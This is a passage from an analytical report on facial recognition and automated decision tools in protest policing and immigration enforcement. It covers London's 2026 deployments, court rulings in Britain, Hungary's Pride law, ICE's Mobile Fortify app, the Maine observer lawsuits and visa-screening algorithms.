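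This protection grows with the size of the crowd. If police have the staff to identify *K* people after a march of *N*, the average marcher's risk of being identified is *K*/*N*. With a capacity of 500, the risk is 50% in a crowd of 1,000 and 0.5% in a crowd of 100,000. But if facial recognition software can put the right name to 70% of clear photographs, anyone in a clear police photograph has about a 70% risk, however many others turn up. Police still need staff to check the matches and impose penalties, so a large crowd gives some protection against punishment, but much less against ending up on a list.

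### Live and retrospective searches

London's police say their live facial recognition system deletes a person's facial data within seconds if it does not match them to the watchlist. The system therefore does not identify marchers who are not on the watchlist, but they have to trust the police about who is on it.

For most protesters, retrospective facial recognition is a greater threat to anonymity than live facial recognition. Officers can search using any image, including police film or a stranger's social media post, and can do so years later. They can identify people whom police have arrested before by searching custody photographs, and most adults if they can search driving licence photographs. Statewatch notes that British police routinely film demonstrations and may search the footage afterwards. Someone who walks past a live camera without a match could still be identified from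 ordinary film the following week.

Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. If the software matches two different people's faces once in every million comparisons, searching one photograph against 600,000 faces produces an average of 0.6 false matches, and searching it against 60 million produces an average of 60.

Anonymity at protests protects violent people as well as peaceful ones. When a crowd has attacked someone, police have good reason to use facial recognition to identify the attackers, and a ban on all such searches would leave some victims without justice. But it is difficult to confine the searches to that purpose.

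### The London deployment of 16 May 2026

Two large marches took place in central London on 16 May 2026. Unite the Kingdom, led by the far-right activist Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, who calls himself Tommy Robinson, drew about 60,000 people. A Palestinian march for Nakba Day, which commemorates the displacement of Palestinians in 1948, drew between 15,000 and 20,000, according to police estimates in V2 Radio's *Police share breakdown of 43 arrests made during two rival London protests*. Police set up live facial recognition for people heading to the Unite the Kingdom march but not for those heading to the Palestinian march.

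The Metropolitan Police briefing *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London* described the deployment as the force's first use of live facial recognition in a protest operation. South Wales Police had already used the technology on demonstrators outside an arms fair in Cardiff in 2018.

James Harman, the senior officer who gave the briefing, said police had intelligence that some people who might attend Unite the Kingdom were likely to threaten public safety. At the previous march, in September 2025, protesters had attacked officers and tried to reach a counter-protest. Police had still not identified more than 50 suspects. Harman promised to keep the cameras away from both routes and from the places where marchers would gather.

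Metropolitan Police deployment records show that the cameras at King's Cross ran for a little over four hours, scanned about 13,100 faces and led to three arrests. All three people had failed to appear in court, and police linked none of them to either march. The watchlist had 17,314 entries, slightly fewer than on the previous day, so police probably used their general list of wanted people. This is uncertain, because adding 50 photographs of suspects from September would have made the list only 0.3% longer.

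The cameras therefore caught nobody connected with the threat Harman had described. They may have deterred violent people from coming, but the records would not show this, and police could make the same claim about any deployment.

### The charge of uneven treatment

The European Conservative's *Met Police Faces Two-Tier Row Over Facial Recognition at Robinson Rally* reported that Nigel Farage, leader of the right-wing party Reform UK, called the difference between the two marches "two-tier justice". Chris Philp, the opposition's home affairs spokesman, called for police to use the technology to catch wanted criminals in all relevant settings. He pointed out that people at earlier Nakba Day protests had expressed support for banned terrorist organisations. Harman had himself said that arrests for such support were routine at Palestinian marches.

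Eight months earlier, the same force had faced the opposite accusation, because it had used live facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture, in August 2025, but not at the Unite the Kingdom march a few weeks later, where 26 officers were hurt. In *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition*, Jaffer (2025) reported that the force's head, Mark Rowley, said years of stabbings at the Carnival had provided an intelligence basis for using the cameras, while the march organisers' previous event had caused no significant trouble. He also said police had to be more careful at protests because people might sense a "chilling effect".

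By that standard the decision of May 2026 was at least consistent, because after the September march there was a record of violence that had been missing before. Arrests on the day are a poor guide to whether it was also fair. Police made 20 arrests linked to Unite the Kingdom, or one for every 3,000 people, and 12 linked to the Palestinian march, or one for every 1,250 to 1,670. But several of those 12 were for breaking conditions that police had set for the march or for refusing to remove a face covering. Officers could order people to uncover their faces, so some people on the Palestinian march lost their anonymity even without cameras.

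Outsiders have no good way to check whether police apply the same standard to protests for every cause. When someone asked why there had been no facial recognition at an earlier march, the Metropolitan Police replied in *Freedom of information request reference no* 01.FOI.25.047416 that its policy "does not require a record of a decision not to deploy". A judge comparing the two marches of May 2026 could ask for the written reasons for scanning faces at one, but there might be no document explaining why police did not do so at the other. A short note for each large protest, giving the reasons either way, would take little work and make the accusation of bias much easier to test.

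The practice has not obviously spread. The deployment records up to 16 October list no other event recognisable as a protest. Police logged the May operation as event protection, a category they have also used for football matches and, judging by the dates and places, for the 2026 Carnival.

### Faces scanned for each arrest

Statewatch reported that 1.7 million scans in London in the first four months of 2026 led to 44 arrests. Police records show 1,700,390 faces scanned by 17 April and 444 arrests, so Statewatch's figure is probably missing a digit, which would make the arrest rate about ten times higher than it reported. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* gives totals for 2025 close to the police records, while the figures Statewatch quotes for the county of Essex show much less productive scanning.

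| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2026 to 17 April (Statewatch) | 1.7 million | 44 | 38,600 |
| London, 2026 to 17 April (police records) | 1,700,390 | 444 | 3,830 |
| London, 2025 | 3.5 million | 1,010 | 3,470 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | 18,800 |
| Notting Hill Carnival, 30–31 August 2026 | 292,747 | 129 | 2,270 |
| King's Cross, 16 May 2026 | 13,111 | 3 | 4,370 |

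These are counts of faces, so a person who walks past twice is counted twice. In the ratios, an arrest for a missed court date also counts the same as an arrest for rape.

A supporter of the cameras can reasonably say that one arrest justifies 3,800 brief scans, since most people do not notice them. Critics object that thousands of innocent people are checked for every person caught. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026) quotes the group's warning that Britain risks becoming "a nation of suspects". The ratio is not enough to settle this disagreement. Protests also differ from other settings because being scanned may affect whether people take part at all, and the ratio does not measure that.

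### Two court cases in England and Wales

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police after it used facial recognition cameras near him on a shopping street in 2017 and at the arms fair protest in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. According to Big Brother Watch's summary, the court found too few limits on where police could use the cameras and whom they could put on a watchlist. It also found that the force had not done enough to check whether its software was biased by race or sex. But the court did not rule out live facial recognition, and it accepted that the intrusion on Bridges had been proportionate, so police could answer the main criticism by writing better rules.

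The Metropolitan Police adopted its current rules in September 2024, and Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged them. Thompson is a black community worker whom the cameras misidentified as his brother near London Bridge in February 2024. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. According to Inforrm, a blog on media law, the brother was on the watchlist because he was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, avoids protests where police use the technology.

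European human rights law requires any interference with privacy or protest to have a basis in rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The challengers argued that the rules on live facial recognition left officers so much freedom that nobody could predict where they would use the cameras or whom they would look for. They did not argue that the technology was unlawful in principle.

The High Court of Justice dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026, and its summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Police may use the cameras only in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. The rules also limit who can go on a watchlist and require senior approval. To find hotspots, police divide London into a grid of hexagons and select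 those with crime rates in the top quarter of the local command area, though they may also draw on "operational experience". The claimants thought that phrase could cover an officer's hunch, but the judges read it as the force's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data.

They accepted that scanning at a protest can interfere with freedom of expression and assembly. As a safeguard, they relied on an assessment before each deployment, in which officers must consider whether the cameras would deter lawful protest. This assessment could stop a bad deployment, but the people who carry it out work for the force that wants to use the cameras.

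The judgment is narrow. The claimants did not ask the court to decide whether the policy was proportionate, and Inforrm points out that the judges never considered whether the scanning was necessary. The judges also declined to speculate about permanent cameras like those in Croydon. Most importantly for protesters, the claimants challenged only the use of cameras in crime hotspots, not their use to protect events. Less than four weeks after the judgment, police relied on that unchallenged category to scan people near the Unite the Kingdom march.

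Carlo said both claimants planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no appeal ruling.

### The proposed British law

Until Parliament passes the planned law on facial recognition, British police forces rely on a mixture of data protection, human rights and common law. William Webster, who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, warned before the May march that every misidentification could lead to a court case against a force (Biometric Update, *UK watchdog warns of legal risks as London police deploy LFR*).

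On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) set out plans for a law that would give police and other public bodies specific powers to use these technologies, along with obligations. A new regulator would take over the work of several existing watchdogs, monitor compliance and enforce standards. The government also wants the law to help police adopt new surveillance technology, so it could lead to more scanning as well as better rules.

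Webster welcomed the plan but said it lacked detail. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a particular use is acceptable, and whether the new body will have enough money. The first question matters most for protests because the High Court did not have to answer it. If the law lets police scan a march whenever they expect some disorder, they will be able to scan almost any large march. Requiring police to show that ordinary policing could not deal with a specific threat would rule out most of these scans. As of mid-November, the government had not yet introduced the bill in Parliament.

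### Hungary's law against Pride

Hungary's parliament authorised police to use facial recognition to enforce a ban on a protest, whereas British police used it near a lawful one. In March 2025 Viktor Orbán's governing party, Fidesz, passed amendments that prohibited Pride events in the name of child protection and let police use the technology to identify people who attended. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by ECNL, a European group that defends civil society, says the amendments passed without public debate.

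The European Union's AI Act had begun to restrict live facial recognition a month earlier. Police may use it in public places only to search for missing people or victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They normally need advance permission from a court or an independent authority, and they may look only for specific people. Attending a banned march does not fall under any of these exceptions. London's practice of checking everyone against a list of 17,000 people would also be hard to reconcile with these rules.

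The Act regulates retrospective searches much less strictly. It classes them as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the duties for that category. heise's *Pride parades* quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that live use in Hungary would presumably break the Act, and that data protection law would apply to both live and retrospective use. The Act counts recognition after a short delay as live, so police cannot avoid the ban on live recognition by waiting a few minutes. But the ban probably does not apply if they film a march and search the faces the next day. ECNL and its partners concluded that the Hungarian law likely violated the Act, and more than 40 organisations asked the Commission to investigate. A year later, ECNL reported that the use of facial recognition in Hungary remained unchallenged.

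Budapest Pride went ahead in June 2025 with a record turnout. ECNL puts it at 200,000 to 300,000, while the Associated Press estimated about 100,000. Observers reported facial recognition vans there and at a later Pride march in Pécs. Prosecutors filed charges against the organisers, including the mayor of Budapest, in February 2026.

Péter Magyar's Tisza party then won 141 of the 199 parliamentary seats on 12 April 2026, ending Orbán's 16 years in power, according to *Hungary*, Wahl's (2026) chronology of legal developments. Nine days later the EU's highest court ruled against a related law, finding that Hungary's 2021 restrictions on showing homosexuality and transgender identities to minors violated EU law, including the union's founding values. Prosecutors dropped the charges against the Pride organisers on 4 June.

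The court's ruling weakens the case for the ban on Pride events, since Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the authorities had used similar child protection arguments to justify it. But the ruling did not concern facial recognition and does not remove the police's power to identify people. Wahl's chronology lists major constitutional reforms up to mid-August 2026 but no repeal of the 2025 law, and ECNL wrote after the change of government that it would push for repeal. The law seems to have outlasted the government that passed it by at least several months, and a future government could use it if parliament does not act.

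Of the cases so far, Hungary's comes closest to meeting all three conditions for backsliding. The law directly burdened protest, no court or regulator had corrected it before the election, and it stayed in force for more than a year. The second condition is doubtful because an election is also an ordinary means of correction, and this one worked, at least for the organisers. But marchers in June 2025 could not count on the opposition winning ten months later.

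### Searches after protests in Vienna and Delhi

In March 2023 Austrian police photographed a man at a climate protest in Vienna and compared his face with more than 600,000 others in a database. The match led to a criminal investigation, which the authorities later dropped because they found no wrongdoing. The man learned of the search only because he asked to see the data police held about him. epicenter.works' *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* describes the case from the viewpoint of the digital rights group that filed his complaint.

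The police had relied on a general provision that allows them to compare identification data. Parliament had written it for fingerprint records, and it does not mention facial recognition. The data protection authority ruled that the provision was not a sufficient legal basis. EU law requires clear rules for such sensitive data and safeguards set out in legislation, so the police's internal precautions were not enough.

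The group announced the decision in July 2026, more than three years after the protest. It argues that every search since 2020 that relied on this provision was unlawful. Opposition politicians had questioned the legal basis in parliament for years, and the interior ministry had dismissed their concerns. One man's request for his file finally led to a ruling. Most people whom police search for this way will never request their files, because a retrospective search involves no van or camera for them to notice.

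Delhi's police acquired facial recognition in 2018 to help trace missing children. By December 2019 they were using it on protesters, according to the *Indian Express*. Officers had filmed demonstrations against a citizenship law that favoured non-Muslim migrants, and they used faces from the footage to screen the crowd at a rally held by the prime minister, Narendra Modi. After deadly riots in the city in February 2020, the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that software had identified more than 1,100 people using driving licence and voter records.

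Identifying people who took part in deadly violence is ordinary detective work, although the system's accuracy is a worry. In 2022, police told the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, that they treated a similarity score of 80% as a positive match, which does not mean an 80% chance that the match is right. The screening at the rally is closer to backsliding, because police used people's attendance at one political event to decide how to treat them at another. It is also a clear example of function creep, which took less than two years.

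### Whether the cameras keep people at home

Police chiefs and judges treat the chilling effect as a real possibility. Its size is much harder to establish, and researchers have tried several methods to measure it.

In 2019, the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advised the city's mayor, reported on a survey of more than 1,000 Londoners. Among those aged 16 to 24, 38% said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. This suggests that young people are worried, but it is weak evidence about turnout, because respondents did not have to act on their answers and the question did not concern a cause they cared about. The Home Office has also surveyed 3,920 adults in England and Wales about how acceptable they find the technology. Even if most of the public finds it acceptable, it could still deter protest, because those people may not be the ones who go on marches.

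*The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, by Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues, draws on interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe. People said surveillance made them censor themselves and become wary of whom they met, so surveillance of one activist also affected friends and colleagues. Such interviews can establish that some people change their behaviour, and why, but not how many do, because researchers look for people with relevant experience. The findings may also not apply fully to marchers in London, who have less to fear from the police than activists in Zimbabwe do.

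In *Under Surveillance*, Elizabeth Stoycheff (2016) showed 255 Americans a made-up Facebook post about air strikes and asked whether they would comment on it. Some of them, chosen at random, first saw a reminder that the government monitors online activity. The reminder mainly affected people who considered such monitoring justified, who became less willing to speak when they thought others would disagree with them. Because participants were chosen at random to see the reminder, it probably caused the difference. But the finding may not apply to protests, because writing a comment takes a few seconds at home, while marching is a public act that people often plan with friends.

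Records of real behaviour don't rely on people's own accounts. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views fell by about a fifth after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence. The readers didn't know they were being studied. However, this was not a randomised experiment, so a change in the news could explain some of the fall, and reading alone is again different from protesting.

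None of these studies measured attendance at a march with facial recognition cameras. The turnout in Budapest is more direct evidence, and it disproves the simplest version of the chilling argument, that a threat to identify people always makes a protest smaller. Some people may still have stayed away. Suppose 35,000 people usually attend a march, and the threat of identification keeps 40% of them at home. If the ban angers 180,000 others into joining, turnout rises to 201,000 even though 14,000 regular marchers are missing. The missing people might be those with the most to lose, such as gay people who have not told their families, while many of the newcomers might be government opponents with little to hide.

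In London, by contrast, attendance at Unite the Kingdom protests fell by about 60%, from an estimated 150,000 in September 2025, without facial recognition, to about 60,000 in May 2026, with it. This drop is just as hard to interpret. Facial recognition may have deterred people, but the violence in September, the tighter police conditions, the government's ban on several foreign activists and the Cup Final on the same day could also have reduced the crowd. To measure any chilling effect, a researcher would need to compare many similar protests with and without facial recognition, and find out who came as well as how many.

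Police face the same problem when they argue that marches frighten other people. Harman said many Jewish Londoners avoided the city centre during Palestinian marches, and Muslim Londoners did the same when Unite the Kingdom marched. These accounts are credible and a serious reason to police protests firmly. They are also the same kind of evidence as Carlo's statement that she avoids protests where police use facial recognition, so a government that acts on one should give weight to the other.

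## Automated immigration enforcement

Hungary's government had to change the law before police could use facial recognition on people at a banned march. Immigration agencies can often adopt new tools without the legislature's approval, and the people they use them on already have less legal protection.

### Why new tools often reach non-citizens first

In the United States, deportation is a civil matter, so the government does not have to provide a lawyer for someone who cannot afford one. The immigration judges who decide most cases work for the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch, and officials have wide discretion over who gets or keeps a visa. Non-citizens cannot vote in national elections, so politicians risk little by treating them harshly. Border officials also already photograph and fingerprint most foreign visitors, which gives immigration agencies a database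 to search.

According to the ACLU of Maine's *Federal appeals court upholds rights of detained noncitizens to bond hearings*, the government abruptly reclassified people arrested inside the country. This threatened a basic protection, the right to a hearing at which a judge decides whether someone can go free on bond while their case continues. A court rejected the government's reading of the law in December 2025, and an appeals court later upheld that decision for people detained in New England.

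A common fear is that governments test tools on migrants and then use them on citizens. Agents cannot tell by looking who is a citizen, so they will scan citizens and non-citizens alike. An agency may also use its tools on people who criticise or film its work, and police forces may ask to borrow the tools. But this hypothesis holds only if a tool was used on migrants first and then spread.

### How Mobile Fortify works

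In May or June 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began using a smartphone app called Mobile Fortify. Both agencies are part of the Department of Homeland Security. An agent photographs a person's face or captures their fingerprints, and the app searches government databases for a match.

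Illinois and Chicago named several of those databases in a lawsuit, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. The named databases include Border Patrol's enforcement records, a store of immigration histories and past encounters, and the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP uses to check travellers entering and leaving the country. CBP had limited how long it kept data from that service, and citizens could opt out if officers could check their documents instead.

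Mobile Fortify has no such opt-out, according to the lawsuit. The department keeps every face image and fingerprint for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen and the agent lets them go. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine's *Order on Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026) summarises similar allegations and notes that the department also stores each encounter's location. Illinois and Chicago allege that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times by January 2026. They also say that by mid-February 2025 the department had withdrawn a 2023 directive requiring bias testing and oversight of its facial recognition.

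Plaintiffs in Maine estimated that the app can search about 200 million images, while Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026) reported that the underlying databases hold more than 1.2 billion. If each scan searched 1.2 billion images, the software would have to confuse two people's faces no more than once in 120 billion comparisons to keep the average at one false match per hundred scans. The department does not appear to have published an error rate for photographs that agents take in the street.

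The technology news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that the app had returned two different names, both incorrect, for the same detained woman in Oregon. The account came from an official's testimony, so it is good evidence that such errors happen, but one case is not enough to estimate how often. If the app named the wrong person in 1% of scans, 100,000 scans would include about 1,000 misidentifications.

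Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. According to Thompson, an agent could disregard a birth certificate that contradicted the match.

A Kentucky judge took a very different view of an ordinary police case. Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail on suspicion of cheque fraud after a facial recognition match, although he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling lets Osorio's lawsuit against a detective continue but does not bind courts elsewhere.

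The Department of Homeland Security says Mobile Fortify is lawful, uses a high threshold for matches and searches only limited immigration data. A quick, correct match can also end a mistaken detention. Agents released Jesus Gutierrez, a Chicago resident who had no identification with him, after the app confirmed that he was a citizen. But according to the lawsuit, they had handcuffed him and put him in an unmarked vehicle before they scanned him.

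### The Illinois and Chicago lawsuit

Illinois and Chicago sued on 12 January 2026, objecting more to when agents use the app than to its accuracy. They argue that federal law allows the department to collect biometric data inside the country only after it has started deportation proceedings. Agents scan people before that, to find out whether there is a reason to detain them. In Aurora, Border Patrol agents stopped two teenagers near a high school. When one said he was a citizen but had no identification, an agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and pointed a phone at the boy's face.

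The lawsuit also relies on the Illinois constitution, which protects privacy more broadly than the federal one. That part of the case is difficult because federal law overrides conflicting state law. Illinois and Chicago say that fear of questioning and scanning has kept residents away from schools, hospitals, courts and protests. They are political opponents of the administration, so these claims need independent support. Their account of the protests has some support from federal judges who reviewed agents' body-camera footage and found that crowds had been largely peaceful.

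No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the scans are lawful. Minnesota filed a similar lawsuit over a large operation there. In the commentary *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) call facial recognition integral to that operation, which Minneapolis estimates led to 4,000 arrests.

### Observers in Maine

In January 2026, ICE sent teams to Maine with a publicly announced list of 1,400 people to arrest. Some residents went out to watch and film the arrests. The federal appeals court for the region has long held that the First Amendment protects filming officials at work in public, as long as the filming does not interfere with them.

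On 21 January Elinor Hilton filmed an arrest in a shop's car park. One agent recorded her from about six inches away. Another told her that if she kept coming to such events she would go on "a domestic terrorist watchlist", and that agents would come to her house that night. Two days later, an agent told Colleen Fagan that he was taking down her details for "a nice little database". Each woman had either obeyed instructions to keep her distance or received none.

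They sued on 23 February with the help of Protect Democracy, a legal non-profit. They want to represent everyone in Maine who has had personal data collected by agents for peacefully observing immigration enforcement, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Hilton v. Noem*. Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS' use of facial recognition against protesters* reported that Hilton did not sleep at home on the night of the threat and now parks streets away from her house. The same article cites a Reuters report in which two ICE officials confirmed that the agency was compiling names, photographs and licence plates of people who followed or documented its work. The department has denied keeping a domestic terrorist database of observers.

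The government's lawyers called the agents' words "empty threats" that broke official policy, which forbids staff to target people for exercising their First Amendment rights. Supervisors had reminded agents in Maine of the policy. A search had found neither woman in ICE's databases. Judge John Woodcock refused an emergency order on 23 March because two credible accounts were not enough to prove a general practice. He also thought the requested order was too vague to enforce. But he noted that government lawyers had been careful not to deny that a database of observers existed, and left open the possibility that internal documents would prove the women right.

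Those documents changed the case considerably, at least as the plaintiffs describe them in Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026), filed on 2 October. By then two more observers, Carlyn Williams and Polyxenia Pantos, had joined the case. An agent had warned Williams by phone that she could be put on a terrorist watchlist. He also created a record about her in an investigative database, and border officers later detained her and Pantos, her spouse, because of it. The agent meant to create a similar record about Hilton but failed. He created records about other people at the scene for being "professional protestors".

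The plaintiffs also challenge the claim that a few agents acted alone. While observers were following them, some agents drove to the observers' homes, showing that they knew the addresses. When one team reported that it was doing this, the operation's command centre replied, "Take em home." The department's official witness testified that agents could lead observers home as part of their job, and that threatening to label someone a domestic terrorist could be an appropriate technique. In June 2026, after the reminders about policy, an agent led Hilton to the address on her driving licence and stopped outside.

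This is one side's account, and the public version is heavily redacted. It covers agents from only two of the 24 ICE teams sent to Maine, so the practice could be wider than the evidence shows or confined to those teams. ICE had reason to worry about interference. Its managers told agents to respect First Amendment rights but to expect people to impede arrests, and a car that follows officers closely can do that. But a record that someone is a "professional protestor" describes political activity rather than obstruction.

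The government has asked the court to dismiss the case. On 23 October, a local newspaper asked the court to unseal the evidence, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026). Protect Democracy's *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026) listed no ruling on the injunction as of late November. *South Portland man sues federal immigration agents* (Richie, 2026) reported that another observer, Robert Peck, has separately sued two agents for threatening him when he tried to follow them.

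Facial recognition may have played little part in identifying the women. At the March hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers conceded that they did not know whether agents had run the women's photographs through Mobile Fortify. Agents could have got the women's names and addresses from their licence plates.

### Software that selects cases

ICE kept the record about Williams in a case management system built by Palantir, an American data company. Records in that system can feed into border screening, according to *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026). In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for another system, ImmigrationOS, meant to help officials choose whom to arrest, track people who leave the country on their own, and follow each case from identification to deportation. The stated priorities were violent criminals,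 gang members and people who had overstayed their visas.

A related Palantir tool called ELITE maps possible targets and provides a file on each person and a score for how likely they are to live at the listed address. 404 Media reported that some of the addresses came from government health records. Agents used the map to find areas with many possible targets, according to testimony in the Oregon class action that also revealed the woman's misidentification. This is an efficient way to plan arrests, but agents in those areas will also meet many people who are not on the map. There is no public evidence that either tool selects people by their politics.

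The Oregon case also shows how courts and journalists depend on each other. When the judge learned from news reports that ICE's acting director had issued new guidance on warrantless arrests, he ordered both sides to produce it, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. In February 2026 he restricted such arrests in Oregon while the case continues. Associated Press (2026) quotes his warning that "those who have great power" must "exercise great restraint".

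From 2013, an older ICE tool scored each detainee's danger to the public and risk of absconding, then recommended detention or release. In 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release. Civil liberties lawyers sued in 2020, citing ICE's own figures for its New York office, which had released about 47% of people rated low-risk before mid-2017 but only about 3% afterwards. A judge ordered the office to stop its near-blanket refusal to release people.

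### Foreign students and political speech

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. The programme, called Catch and Revoke, looked for apparent support for Hamas and other groups that the United States classes as terrorist. The government argued that a visa is a privilege and that a country need not host foreigners who support terrorism. Few people would have objected if officials had acted only against people who had helped such groups.

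Later that month, masked agents arrested Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written a student newspaper article criticising the university's response to calls to divest from Israel. She spent about six weeks in detention before a judge released her.

Two academic associations, including the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), challenged such arrests in *AAUP v. Rubio*. The government denied having any policy of deporting people for their views. After a trial, Judge William Young ruled on 30 September 2025 that senior officials had deliberately targeted non-citizens for pro-Palestinian speech, to frighten others into silence. He held that non-citizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens.

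The trial produced less evidence about AI, and did not establish that AI had picked out the best-known targets. An ICE official testified that analysts had reviewed about 5,000 names and written 100 to 200 reports. Most of the names came from Canary Mission, an anonymous website that profiles critics of Israel. A published list and a team of analysts were enough to find people to deport. AI could make such a search take less work and extend it to people whom no website had named.

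In January 2026 Young ordered a remedy narrower than his ruling, covering only members of the two associations. If the government tried to change a member's immigration status, the court would presume retaliation unless officials proved a legitimate reason. The same month, an appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident arrested over his role in campus protests, had to take his objections through the immigration courts first. Öztürk had more success in those courts, where a judge ended the deportation case against her.

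Simple data matching affected far more students. In spring 2025 officials ran about 1.3 million foreign students' names through an FBI crime database and got roughly 6,400 matches. ICE then cancelled the records that allowed thousands of students to study in the country, in some cases over minor offences or dropped charges. Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, and within weeks ICE began to restore the records. This resembled Robodebt more than political repression, although the courts forced the government to back down much sooner.

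### Britain's immigration tools

Britain has used software at several stages of immigration control, including visa applications. From 2015 a Home Office tool rated applications red, amber or green, partly by nationality. Officials examined red applications more closely and refused more of them, and those refusals could then count as evidence that the applicants' nationality was risky, the same feedback loop as in predictive policing. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology, challenged the tool in court. The Home Office dropped it in August 2020, before a hearing, and promised to review its use of nationality.

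A later tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends which people officials should consider for removal or other action. The campaign group Privacy International spent about a year obtaining documents about the tool and published them in 2024. The documents showed that the tool's data could include ethnicity, health markers and criminal convictions. Officials had to write an explanation only when they rejected a recommendation. The Home Office said the tool followed fixed rules and that an official reviewed every recommendation. People generally did not know the tool had been used in their cases, so few could have challenged it.

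In 2026 Britain began using live facial recognition in civil immigration enforcement, which aims to remove people from the country rather than prosecute them. To justify scanning thousands of passers-by, police usually cite the crimes of the people they hope to catch. That argument is weaker if the person on the watchlist has only overstayed a visa.

### Whether the tools spread from migrants to citizens

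The record does not follow a single pattern:

| Tool | Where it began | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile Fortify | US immigration enforcement | Agents scanned citizens within months |
| ICE detention scores | Non-citizens, after criminal courts had used similar scores on citizens | No known spread back to citizens |
| AI review of student visa holders | Foreign students | No known use to punish citizens |
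| British visa sorting | Visa applicants | The Home Office dropped it |
| Live facial recognition in Britain | The general public | It reached immigration enforcement years later |

Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition tool, best fits the hypothesis that tools used on migrants spread to citizens. Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech* (2026) reported a plan to give it to thousands of local police officers, who deal mostly with citizens. A federal tool for checking citizenship was similarly extended to voter rolls, until a judge blocked the revamped version in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Judge blocks use of federal database to check citizenship* (2026). But live facial recognition in Britain and detention scores in the United States spread from citizens to migrants.

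The tools' functions seem to explain the difference. A visa-sorting tool applies only to people who need visas, while a face scanner works on anyone. Agents cannot confine the scanner to non-citizens because they use it to find out who is one. Tools used to check citizenship are therefore likely to be used on citizens, even if nobody plans it.

### Migrants, critics and observers

Using these tools on most migrants does not clearly amount to backsliding. ICE selects people mainly for their immigration status, and enforcing immigration law, even harshly, does not in itself burden political competition or the press. People may still suffer serious injustice, such as detention without a hearing or arrest because of a false match. This assessment would change if officials defied the courts. Law360's *Fed. Gov't Held In Contempt By Judge Over ICE Phone Data* reports that a California judge held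 the government in contempt for failing to obey an order to copy data from agents' phones in a case about arrest tactics. The fine was $500 a day, which is trivial for a federal department.

The case is much stronger for non-citizens who speak out. Young found that officials had deliberately punished political speech, which burdens protest directly. Ordinary remedies only partly worked. Öztürk was released from detention, but the general ruling came six months after her arrest and protected only some of the people at risk. It is harder to establish whether the practice has persisted, because a student who deletes a post out of fear leaves no case to count. The policy as a whole therefore comes close to meeting all three conditions for backsliding, although AI's contribution remains uncertain.

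Citizens who observe immigration agents have the most legal protection of the three groups, and what happened to them may matter most for democracy. Filming arrests is protected speech, and it gives the public, journalists and judges evidence about what agents do. If the Maine plaintiffs prove their account, the government hindered both political activity and a check on its power. Williams and Pantos have stopped observing. The drive to Hilton's house in June suggests that the practice continued after the official reminders.

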